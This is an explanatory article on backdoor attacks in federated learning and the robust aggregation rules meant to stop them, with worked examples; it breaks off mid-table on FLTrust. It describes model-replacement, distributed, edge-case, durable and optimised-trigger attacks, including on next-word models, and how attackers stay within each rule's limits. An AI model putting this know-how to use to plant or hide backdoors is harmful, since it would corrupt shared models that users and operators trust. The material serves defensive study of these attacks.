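# Robust aggregation against backdoors in federated learning when clients' data differ

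## Federated training, backdoored clients and uneven data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the change to the model's weights, called its *update*. The server combines the updates into one change to the shared model.

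Anyone who controls a client can send an update that plants hidden behaviour in the shared model, and the server has no data to check the update against. Robust aggregation methods defend against this by replacing the server's plain average of the updates with a formula that limits or discards those likely to be malicious. Most methods identify suspicious updates by how much they differ from the rest. This is reasonable if honest clients hold similar data, but much less reliable if they don't.

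### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, because what people type and photograph is better training data for a keyboard or photo app than what is available in a data centre, but much of it is private. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard. It also describes a second setting, in which the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as medical or financial institutions that cannot share their records outright.

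Both settings run in rounds, and a typical round has five steps:

1. The server samples some clients from those available. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on wi-fi.
2. The sampled clients download the current weights of the shared model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and computes its update: the weights it ended with minus the weights it received.
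4. The server collects the updates and combines them with an aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round starts.

A phone deployment typically samples 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg (federated averaging), which weights each update by how much data lies behind it:

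$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w^{k}_{t+1} - w_t\bigr)$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of sampled clients, $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the model that client $k$ produces, $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $n$ is the total over the sampled clients. The bracketed term is client $k$'s update. A client with 600 of the round's 6,000 examples therefore has a weight of one tenth. Much of the security research instead weights all clients equally. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, that a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

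Federated learning is designed to keep raw data away from the server. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can't contain more information than the data behind it, and usually contains far less. But an update can still reveal private information. In a simple text model that counts words, for example, its non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. This also protects attackers, because the server can't compare or filter individual updates. Most research on filtering rules assumes that the server can read each update.

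### What a backdoor is

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a *trigger*. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that sorts ordinary pictures correctly but labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird. The stripe is the trigger and "bird" is the target class. A trigger can also be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker stamps on a picture, or a phrase. For example, a backdoored keyboard might complete "people from New York" with "are rude".

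Two numbers describe a backdoored model. *Main-task accuracy* is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. Inputs from the target class are excluded because assigning them to that class is no evidence of a backdoor. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) removed such inputs before measuring ASR. Bagdasaryan and colleagues left them in for one test with a pixel-pattern trigger and the target class "bird". An attack that had failed completely still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were of birds.

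A backdoor attacker wants high accuracy on clean inputs and a high attack success rate on inputs containing the trigger. *Untargeted* attacks instead lower accuracy or stop training from converging, so an operator with a decent test set will notice them. The same test set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger.

The server may not be able to find a backdoor by inspecting the finished model. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Attack of the Tails* that checking whether a neural network agrees with the correct labelling on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. This worst-case result doesn't rule out detectors that work on typical backdoors, but it is a reason to try to stop a backdoor before it enters the model.

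### Where the problem came from

The earliest robust aggregation rules dealt with untargeted attacks. In 2017 Peva Blanchard and colleagues published Krum. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defenses, credits Krum as the first algorithm with a proof of "Byzantine resilience" for distributed training. In distributed computing, a *Byzantine* participant is one that may send anything. Krum's guarantee concerns convergence and assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution.

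Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied backdoors the next year. Their attacker could control one client, take part in a single round and enlarge its update so that it survived averaging. The shared model's accuracy on the backdoor immediately rose to almost 100%, with no loss on the main task. In a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious clients were as effective as 400 that could only tamper with training data. Krum made the attack more effective because it keeps one client's update and drops the others, so when it keeps the attacker's, no other updates dilute it.

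In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) found that capping the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped the scaled attack. Unlike earlier experiments, theirs let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Wang and colleagues responded with a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", which presented an attack built on rare inputs. With careful tuning, the attack got past size caps, noise and Krum.

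### The main families of attack

The simplest attack uses a *fixed trigger*. A malicious client adds the same mark to some of its training examples, gives them the target label and trains as usual. Its update looks much like other clients' updates, but averaging dilutes it, so the attacker needs many clients or many rounds.

In *model replacement*, an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a malicious client scales up its update until it dominates the average, which keeps the other clients' updates from diluting the backdoor. An update that large is easy to spot or cap, so they also tested a variant that is somewhat weaker but stays within the range an anomaly detector treats as normal.

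The *distributed backdoor attack* (DBA) splits the trigger into pieces. Each malicious client trains on one piece, and the attacker presents the whole pattern only once the model is in use. On the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset, Xie and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 89% fifty rounds after the attack, compared with 21% when a single client had used the whole trigger. In their experiments, the attacker's clients took part on a schedule. Dao and colleagues let the server sample clients at random and found DBA weaker than a fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. DBA regained its strength when they restored the original schedule, so the attack seems to depend on coordination that an attacker may not get.

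*Edge-case* attacks use rare natural inputs as the trigger, rather than an artificial mark. Wang and colleagues labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck", and handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as "1". Few honest clients have such examples, so their training does little to counter the false labels.

A backdoor normally fades after the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep changing the weights it relies on. *Neurotoxin*, a durable attack by Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), confines the malicious change to weights that honest training barely moves. In their next-word task, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attacker left, while Neurotoxin's lasted 67 rounds. This result warrants some caution, because Dao and colleagues note that the work used the same data to train and test the backdoor. In their own runs, the method's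 effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset.

The last family replaces the fixed trigger with an *optimised* one, computed to suit the model. *A3FL* criticises earlier triggers as either fixed in advance or tuned only to the attacker's local model, and proposes one that adapts to how the shared model changes during training. IBA, another attack of this type, was among the strongest that Dao and colleagues tested. They also found that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the ASR of optimised triggers reached up to 60% before the attacker had sent any poisoned update. Aggregation rules cannot prevent this part of the ASR by filtering updates, because the trigger already works on the unpoisoned model.

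### Clients whose data differ

Suppose somebody shuffled all the training examples and dealt them out to the clients at random. Every client would then hold a small, fair sample of the whole. Researchers call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues put it in terms of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ is the loss on everyone's, then random dealing gives

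$$\mathbb{E}[F_k(w)] = f(w)$$

so each client is, on average, working on the common problem. Data are *non-IID* (or heterogeneous, or uneven) when this fails, and then a client's own loss can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the common one.

Honest clients can send unusual updates simply because their data differ. FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten characters, is divided by writer, and Dao and colleagues treat each of its 3,550 writers as a client. If nearly all of them wrote a plain 7 and a handful put a bar through it, training on the barred sevens would push the weights in a direction that training on the other clients' data would not. Hospitals would differ in more ways at once. One might treat mostly children, another might have an older scanner, and a third might see ten times as many patients. So clients can differ in their mix of classes, in what examples of the same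 class look like, and in how much data they have. Most experiments vary only the mix of classes, using a Dirichlet distribution to divide the classes unevenly among clients. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes the split more uneven.

Uneven data make honest clients' updates differ more. Local models overfit to their small datasets and drift away from the shared model and from one another. FedAvg tolerates a fair amount of this drift because the deviations partly cancel in the average.

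### Why unusual and malicious look alike

To do better than averaging, a server needs a definition of a normal update, which it usually has to derive from the updates themselves. Depending on the rule, a normal update is close to its neighbours, near the middle value for each weight, of typical length, or pointing in the same direction as most. Zhang and colleagues tabulate the assumptions behind 17 defenses. Ten of the defenses, including Krum, the median and trimmed mean, assume that client data are IID. Others, including norm clipping, FLTrust and FLAME, are listed as designed for both IID and non-IID data, but this doesn't show that they work on both. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, criticize robust aggregation in general for the same assumption, and add that rules strict enough to cut the ASR can badly hurt ordinary training.

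However, the writer with the barred sevens sends an unusual update for much the same reason as the attacker. Both trained on data that the other clients lack. The writer is a *minority client*, an honest client whose data are of a kind that few others hold. Such clients are a large part of the reason for using federated learning, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that the server should by design accept even models that differ greatly from the shared one.

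Wang and colleagues tested Krum on such clients. They divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, and recorded whose updates the server accepted during training. Krum never chose any of the eleven. Because it accepts only one update per round, any given client is rarely chosen, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eleven were never chosen. Multi-Krum, a variant that accepts several updates per round, occasionally accepted one from this group, but only in rounds where several honest clients with the pictures took part. This suggests that clients were rejected for being the only one in the round with the pictures.

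In another experiment, 90 clients held evenly split data, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum excluded both this client and the attacker, so the backdoor failed, but the shared model stayed bad at recognising WOW planes. Without a defense, the shared model included both clients' updates and learned to recognise WOW planes, but it also learned the backdoor.

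Minority clients also help defend against backdoors. Wang and colleagues found that their attack weakened as honest clients held more of the rare pictures with correct labels, because honest training on those pictures overwrites the backdoor, though the attack was still fairly strong when the pictures were split evenly between attacker and honest clients. A rule that rejects these clients discards the updates most likely to remove the backdoor. It may also fail to keep the attacker out, because an attacker who knows roughly what the rule tolerates can keep its update within those limits, as the tuned attacks on Krum did, while an honest client just trains on the data it has. The more the honest clients differ, the wider those limits must be to include them, which also gives the attacker more room.

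## How Krum, trimmed mean and the median combine updates

If the server takes a plain average, a malicious client that knows the other updates can dictate the result by sending one that cancels their sum and moves the average to its chosen value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this attack works against any rule that combines updates with fixed non-zero weights, however small. Robust rules instead compare the updates first and use the comparison to determine how much each one counts.

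The server receives $n$ updates in a round, and the operator assumes that $f$ of them come from attackers. In a small example, $n=7$, $f=1$, and each update has two coordinates. The first represents ordinary learning, and the second represents the direction that plants the backdoor. The six honest clients have first coordinates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, and a second coordinate of 0. The client at 3.0 is the minority client. The attacker sends (1.05, 0.05). The honest average is (1.33, 0), and the plain average of all seven updates is (1.29, 0.007).

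### Krum

Krum outputs a single client's update, the one with the closest neighbours:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. If scores tie, the client with the smallest identifier wins.

Krum leaves the furthest updates out of each update's sum of distances because two or more attackers could defeat a sum over all the updates. All but one of them would send far-off updates that drag the overall average away from the honest clients, and the last would send an update at that displaced average, which would give it the lowest total.

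With seven clients and $f=1$, each score covers four neighbours:

| Update | Squared distances to the four nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker (1.05, 0.05) | 0.005, 0.005, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.060 |
| Honest, 1.0 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.010, 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Honest, 1.1 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.010, 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Honest, 0.9 | 0.010, 0.010, 0.025, 0.040 | 0.085 |
| Honest, 1.2 | 0.010, 0.025, 0.040, 0.090 | 0.165 |
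| Honest, 0.8 | 0.010, 0.040, 0.065, 0.090 | 0.205 |
| Minority, 3.0 | 3.240, 3.610, 3.805, 4.000 | 14.655 |

Krum selects the attacker's update, which lies between those of the two middle clients. The shared model then applies that update in full, including its component in the backdoor direction. Krum would still have selected the update if the attacker had raised its second coordinate to 0.064.

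Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient $g$, the direction in which the overall loss changes fastest. If $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$, where $d$ is the number of weights, the proof needs

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma<\lVert g\rVert,\qquad \eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

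When this holds, Krum's expected output lies within $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of $g$, so on average it points in roughly the right direction. The condition is demanding. For seven clients and $f=1$, $\eta$ is about 4.2, so the gradient's length must be more than four times an honest update's typical distance from it. For 100 clients and $f=10$, it must be more than 20 times that distance.

The seven clients don't meet the condition. If we treat their honest average and spread as the true values, the average is only 1.8 times the spread. Without the minority client it would be 7 times the spread, and the condition would hold. Blanchard and colleagues point out that larger training batches reduce the random part of $\sigma$, but larger batches can't remove differences that come from clients holding different data. The abstract of the published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, lists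 "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers, so Krum's designers counted some effects of uneven data as faults to tolerate.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under some further technical assumptions, training with Krum reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. There the gradient is shorter than $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so the condition fails, and attackers can exploit the noise in honest updates to bias Krum's choice. Backdoor attackers can wait for this stage. Dao and colleagues, following earlier work, start their attacks after the shared model has converged.

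### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages $m$ updates instead of keeping one. The name refers to two procedures. In the one Blanchard and colleagues analysed, the server picks an update with Krum, removes it, rescores the rest and repeats until it has picked $m$. This requires $n-m>2f+2$, so with seven clients and $f=1$ the server could keep at most two updates. Blanchard and colleagues also suggested scoring all updates once and keeping the $m$ best, which takes less computation, but they left the proof for this version open.

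Practical software uses the second procedure. In Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, the operator specifies both the number of malicious clients and the number of updates to keep (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum* documents another implementation, which keeps $n-f-2$ updates by default.

Suppose the server scores the seven clients once and keeps six. It drops only the minority client, so the result is (1.01, 0.008) and the attacker's weight rises from one seventh to one sixth. If the server kept the default number of updates, $n-f-2$, it would keep four and the attacker would have a quarter of the weight.

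The minority client also protects the attacker from rejection, because Multi-Krum rejects exactly one update here and the attacker only has to score better than the client at 3.0. The attacker could raise its second coordinate to almost 1.95 and the server would still reject the minority client. If the minority client were absent and the server kept five of the remaining six updates, the attacker would have to stay below about 0.19, roughly a tenth of that limit.

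Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, bounded the error of the version that scores once. They describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, though there were earlier results. *Supplementary proofs*, a report on the AggregaThor training system, had proved convergence and "weak" Byzantine resilience, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had bounded the error of a slightly altered Multi-Krum. Bareilles and colleagues add a coefficient $\kappa$ that makes rules comparable: the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the honest updates' average squared distance from that average, in the worst case. For Multi-Krum with $m\le n-f$,

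$$\kappa\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\}$$

Krum is Multi-Krum with $m=1$, meaning it keeps only one update. For seven clients and $f=1$, the bound is 7.0 for Krum and 3.3 for Multi-Krum with $m=6$, so keeping more updates gives a better guarantee.

This bound holds even when honest clients' data differ, but it loosens as they differ more. For the seven clients in the example, it keeps Multi-Krum's output within 1.37 of the honest average. Without the minority client, the limit would be 0.27. The actual error is 0.33, well within the 1.37 limit, and almost all of it comes from rejecting the minority client.

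### Trimmed mean and median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each coordinate. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* sorts the $n$ values of a coordinate, removes a fraction $\beta$ at each end and averages what remains:

$$\text{trimmed mean}_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x$$

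Here $U_k$ is the set of values left for coordinate $k$. An operator who assumes $f$ attackers sets $\beta=f/n$, which removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values. At the largest possible $f$, the trimmed mean becomes the median.

On the first coordinate of the example, trimming removes 0.8 and 3.0. The other five values, including the attacker's, average 1.05, compared with an honest average of 1.33. The median is also 1.05, the attacker's own value. Under both rules, the minority client loses its influence on the weights where its data would have made a difference. Neither rule rejects a whole client, so a count of rejected clients would not show this loss.

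On the second coordinate, trimming removes the attacker's 0.05 and one of the zeros, which leaves 0. This works only because the honest values are identical. Suppose they were −0.1, −0.06, −0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, which also average 0. Trimming would then remove −0.1 and 0.1 and keep the attacker's 0.05. The result would be 0.01, slightly more than the plain average of 0.007. In a real network, honest clients disagree to some extent on most weights, so an attacker can often place its values inside their range.

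Yin and colleagues proved how far the trained model can end up from the best one when each client holds $N$ examples and a fraction $q$ of clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and curve upwards everywhere, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights, the errors are

$$\text{trimmed mean: }\frac{q}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}\qquad\qquad\text{median: }\frac{q}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}+\frac1N$$

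No rule can improve on the first two terms. The first term, the attackers' contribution, shrinks when each client holds more data but not when more clients join. The median's extra term matters when there are many clients with little data each, as with phones, but the median needs weaker assumptions about extreme values.

Both results assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, and the accompanying MNIST experiments split the digits at random. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The best estimators known avoid this factor, which is 1,000 for a model with a million weights.

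### The geometric median and Bulyan

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It uses plain distances, not squared ones, so a distant update pulls no harder than a nearby one. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a method called RFA on it, which minimises

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,\lVert z-w_k\rVert$$

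over $z$, where $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ sends and $\alpha_k$ is its share of the round's training data. The server starts from a guess for $z$ and sends it to the clients. Each client divides its $\alpha_k$ by its distance from $z$, with a tiny floor to avoid division by zero, and the server computes a new average with these weights. Three repetitions were enough in their experiments.

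Every step is a weighted average, so RFA works with secure aggregation, though it needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg. It also relies on clients to compute their weights honestly. Pillutla and colleagues leave attackers who cheat in this step out of their analysis, and note that no method built only from secure averages can withstand them.

With equal weights, the exact geometric median of the seven updates is about (1.05, 0.018), and its second coordinate is more than twice that of the plain average. The honest clients' pulls from either side along the first coordinate nearly cancel, so little opposes the attacker's pull along the second until the median has moved some distance in that direction.

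RFA needs no value for $f$ and tolerates attackers with less than half the total weight. If attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, the exact geometric median's distance from any reference point is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times that of the furthest honest client. In the example, this bound allows an error of up to 4.0 because the furthest honest client is the minority client. Pillutla and colleagues proved convergence only for identically distributed data and a least-squares problem.

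*Bulyan* addresses a weakness of rules based on overall distance. In a model with $d$ weights, small differences on every weight add up to a distance of about $\sqrt d$ times the typical difference on one. An attacker can match the honest average on every weight except one and put that whole distance there. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, used this to make training with Krum converge to useless models. Their defense has two steps:

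1. The server selects $n-2f$ updates by applying Krum or a similar rule repeatedly and removing the chosen update each time.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

Bulyan requires $n\ge4f+3$, so seven clients is the minimum when $f=1$. The server selects five updates, then averages three of their values in each coordinate. Repeated Krum with a fixed $f$ cannot rank the candidates for the fifth pick, because only three updates remain and the score covers no neighbours. If the server instead takes the five updates with the best scores in the table, it drops the clients at 0.8 and 3.0, and the result is (1.05, 0).

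El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that each coordinate of Bulyan's output stays, on average, within a distance of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$ of any honest client's value, where $\sigma$ here measures the noise of a whole update. This bound keeps an attacker from concentrating a large change in a single weight, but the proof again assumes that honest updates come from one distribution.

| Rule | What $f$ sets | Limit on attackers | Result for the seven clients |
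|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Nothing | None tolerated | (1.29, 0.007) |
| Krum | Each score sums $n-f-2$ distances | $2f+2<n$ | (1.05, 0.05) |
| Multi-Krum, one scoring, keeping six | The same, and often how many to keep | $f<n/2$ with the altered score described below | (1.01, 0.008) |
| Trimmed mean | Values removed at each end | $f<n/2$ | (1.05, 0) |
| Median | Nothing | Under half the clients | (1.05, 0) |
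| Geometric median | Nothing | Under half the weight | (1.05, 0.018) |
| Bulyan | Updates selected and values averaged | $n\ge4f+3$ | (1.05, 0) |

The plain average comes closest to the honest average of (1.33, 0), because this attacker barely moves the first coordinate and every robust rule suppresses the minority client's update. If the attacker sent (1000, 1000) instead, the plain average would land far from the honest average, and the robust rules would stay much closer to it. How much a robust rule helps therefore depends on how far the attacker's update is from the honest clients' updates.

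### What happens when the assumed number of attackers is wrong

If $f$ is too low, the guarantees of Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan no longer apply. With the trimmed mean, for example, if a second attacker joins the seven clients and also sends (1.05, 0.05) while $f$ stays at 1, trimming removes only one of the two malicious values on the second coordinate, and the result rises from 0 to 0.008. If both attackers had sent enormous values, one of those values would have remained in the average. With Krum, attackers who send identical updates also lower each other's scores, because the distance between their updates is zero.

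If $f$ is too high, the rule discards more honest information than necessary. Yin and colleagues require $\beta$ to be at least the true share of attackers, but their error bound grows with $\beta$, so a large safety margin weakens the guarantee. Bulyan loses the most information: El Mhamdi and colleagues ran it with 39 honest clients and $f=9$, so each coordinate of the result was an average of just three values. Training was slower than with plain averaging, though larger batches narrowed the gap.

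Changing $f$ can change Krum's winner in ways that are hard to predict. In the example, $f=1$ selects the attacker. With $f=2$, each score covers three neighbours, and the honest clients at 1.0 and 1.1 tie for first place with 0.025 against the attacker's 0.035. With $f=0$, each score covers five neighbours, and the client at 1.0 wins with 0.105 against 0.125.

Implementations of Krum can differ by one in how many neighbours they count, even when $f$ is the same. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyse versions that leave out the $f$ furthest updates instead of $f+1$, which raises the share of attackers the theory allows to just under half. Bareilles and colleagues use the same version. With this change and $f=1$, Krum picks the honest client at 1.0, while Multi-Krum keeping six still drops only the minority client.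 Anyone comparing published results for Krum should check which version the code uses.

A fixed $f$ will be wrong in some rounds when the server samples clients at random. For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues draw 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker controls 10 of the 100. On average one malicious client takes part, but a third of rounds have none and about a quarter have two or more, so $f=1$ is too low in roughly 78 of the 300 rounds of an attack. Even $f=3$, the most that Krum allows with ten updates, is too low in nearly one round in a hundred.

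*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) points out that the median and the geometric median, unlike Krum, don't require this choice. They still fail if attackers make up more than half of the clients in a round. The operator also can't relax them when there is good reason to expect few attackers, so even in a round without any, the client at 3.0 has no more influence than it would at 1.3.

### Why the guarantees don't cover backdoors

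Some of the proofs for these rules bound the distance between a rule's output and either the average of the honest clients' updates or the true gradient. Others show that training converges. Neither kind of proof bounds the attack success rate.

A bound on distance doesn't determine the direction of the combined update. Zhang and colleagues describe an untargeted attack that makes the combined update point away from the true gradient while staying within the permitted distance. The Multi-Krum bound allows this in the example because the permitted error, 1.37, is larger than the length of the honest average, 1.33.

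A backdoor attacker needs only a small, steady push in a direction that ordinary training neither uses nor opposes. If every round looked like the example and training didn't counter the push, the second coordinate would grow by 0.05 per round under Krum and reach 5 after 100 rounds. Under Multi-Krum it would reach 0.83. Under the trimmed mean it would stay at 0 with the original honest values, but would reach 1 if the honest values spread as in the variation above. Each round's step is small compared with the differences between honest clients. How far the second coordinate must move before the backdoor works depends on the model and the trigger, which the proofs don't address.

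Convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor. It means the loss on honest clients' data has stopped changing much, and a backdoored model can have the same loss on those data as a clean one, so training can settle on either. El Mhamdi and colleagues made a similar point about untargeted attacks, noting that a large neural network has many points where training can converge and that a proof of convergence doesn't determine which one it reaches.

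## How norm clipping, FLTrust and FLAME limit suspicious updates

Norm clipping, FLTrust and FLAME treat each update as a vector with a length and a direction, whereas the rules in the previous section measure distances between updates or sort their values weight by weight. An attacker who scales up an update increases its length, and one who trains on mislabelled data changes its direction. Norm clipping limits only the length. FLTrust and FLAME also check the direction. FLTrust compares it with the direction of an update that the server computes from its own data, and FLAME compares it with the directions of the other clients' updates.

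### Norm clipping and added noise

The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The operator sets a bound $M$, and the server shrinks every longer update to length $M$ without changing its direction. It then averages the updates and often adds a little random noise to each weight. If all clients count equally,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

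Here $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update, $\eta$ is the server's learning rate (often 1) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The fraction divides an update of length $3M$ by three and leaves one shorter than $M$ unchanged. Sun and colleagues, who proposed this defense against backdoors, write the clipped updates as a sum without dividing by $n$. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) uses the averaged form but gives the noise a standard deviation of $\sigma M$, so the same $\sigma$ means different amounts of noise in different papers.

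In the seven-client example from the previous section, a bound of 1.2 shortens only the minority client's update, from 3.0 to 1.2. The attacker's update, (1.05, 0.05), has length 1.05 and is unchanged. The average of the clipped updates is (1.04, 0.007), with the same backdoor component as the plain average. Clipping helps if the attacker multiplies its update by seven to offset the averaging. The plain average would then have a backdoor component of 0.05, which clipping reduces to 0.008.

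Sun and colleagues also considered ignoring updates longer than $M$. They assumed an attacker who knows $M$ and always stays within it, so it makes no difference to that attacker whether the server drops long updates or shortens them. But an honest client such as the one at 3.0 would lose its whole update if the server dropped it, whereas clipping would keep the update's direction and some of its influence.

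Sun and colleagues chose the bound by training a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. One malicious client took part in every round and tried to make the model classify 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That bound stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A bound of 5 failed by itself but worked better with added noise. The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while the figure gives it as the standard deviation, which makes a sixfold difference in the standard deviation. Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the bound or the noise level and describe learning them automatically as an open problem.

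A clipping bound that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the handwriting experiment and found that a bound of 5 with noise cut the backdoor's accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, a bound of 10 without noise left it at 60% to 70%. The right bound also changes during training. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) measured honest updates on three datasets and found that they became shorter in later rounds, so a fixed bound that is tight at first becomes loose.

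Clipping does much less against attackers who don't need to scale. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, together they can move the shared model by at most

$$\frac{\eta fM}{n}$$

in one round. In the handwriting experiment, with a bound of 3, this is 0.1. But if the attacker pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds, the total could reach 10, five times the length that most honest updates stayed below. Random noise does little to cancel such a push, because noise in any one direction grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Lowering $M$ doesn't help much either once most honest updates exceed it. Any further reduction shrinks honest and malicious updates by the same factor and simply slows training.

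In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients with correctly labelled 7s could counteract the backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues instead tested a trigger pattern that no honest client had. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and they did not scale up their updates. When Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was split evenly among clients, honest updates had a norm of about 6. Even with updates clipped to a norm of 4 and noise added, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images.

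Norm clipping assumes that honest updates have similar lengths, and the operator must choose the clipping threshold $M$ and the noise level $\sigma$. In principle, norm clipping can work with secure aggregation, because a client could prove cryptographically that its update is short enough without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues noted that efficient ways to produce such proofs were still under development.

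### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference of its own. The operator collects a small clean *root dataset* for the same task, by default 100 labelled examples, and the server trains on it in every round as if it were a client. As a precedent, they point to Google, which had employees type on its keyboard to produce such data. Each round has five steps:

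1. The server trains the current shared model on the root dataset and obtains its own update, $g_0$.
2. For each client's update $g_i$, it computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ with $g_0$. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It sets the client's *trust score* to the positive part of the cosine, $TS_i=\max(0,c_i)$.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
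5. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

The combined update is

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose each update has three coordinates. The first represents ordinary learning, the second learning from a minority client's unusual data, and the third the backdoor. The root dataset contains nothing like the minority client's data, so the server's own update is (1, 0, 0).

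| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, long update | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 38% |
| Honest, short update | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 38% |
| Minority | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0% |
| Attacker | (3, 0, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 23% |

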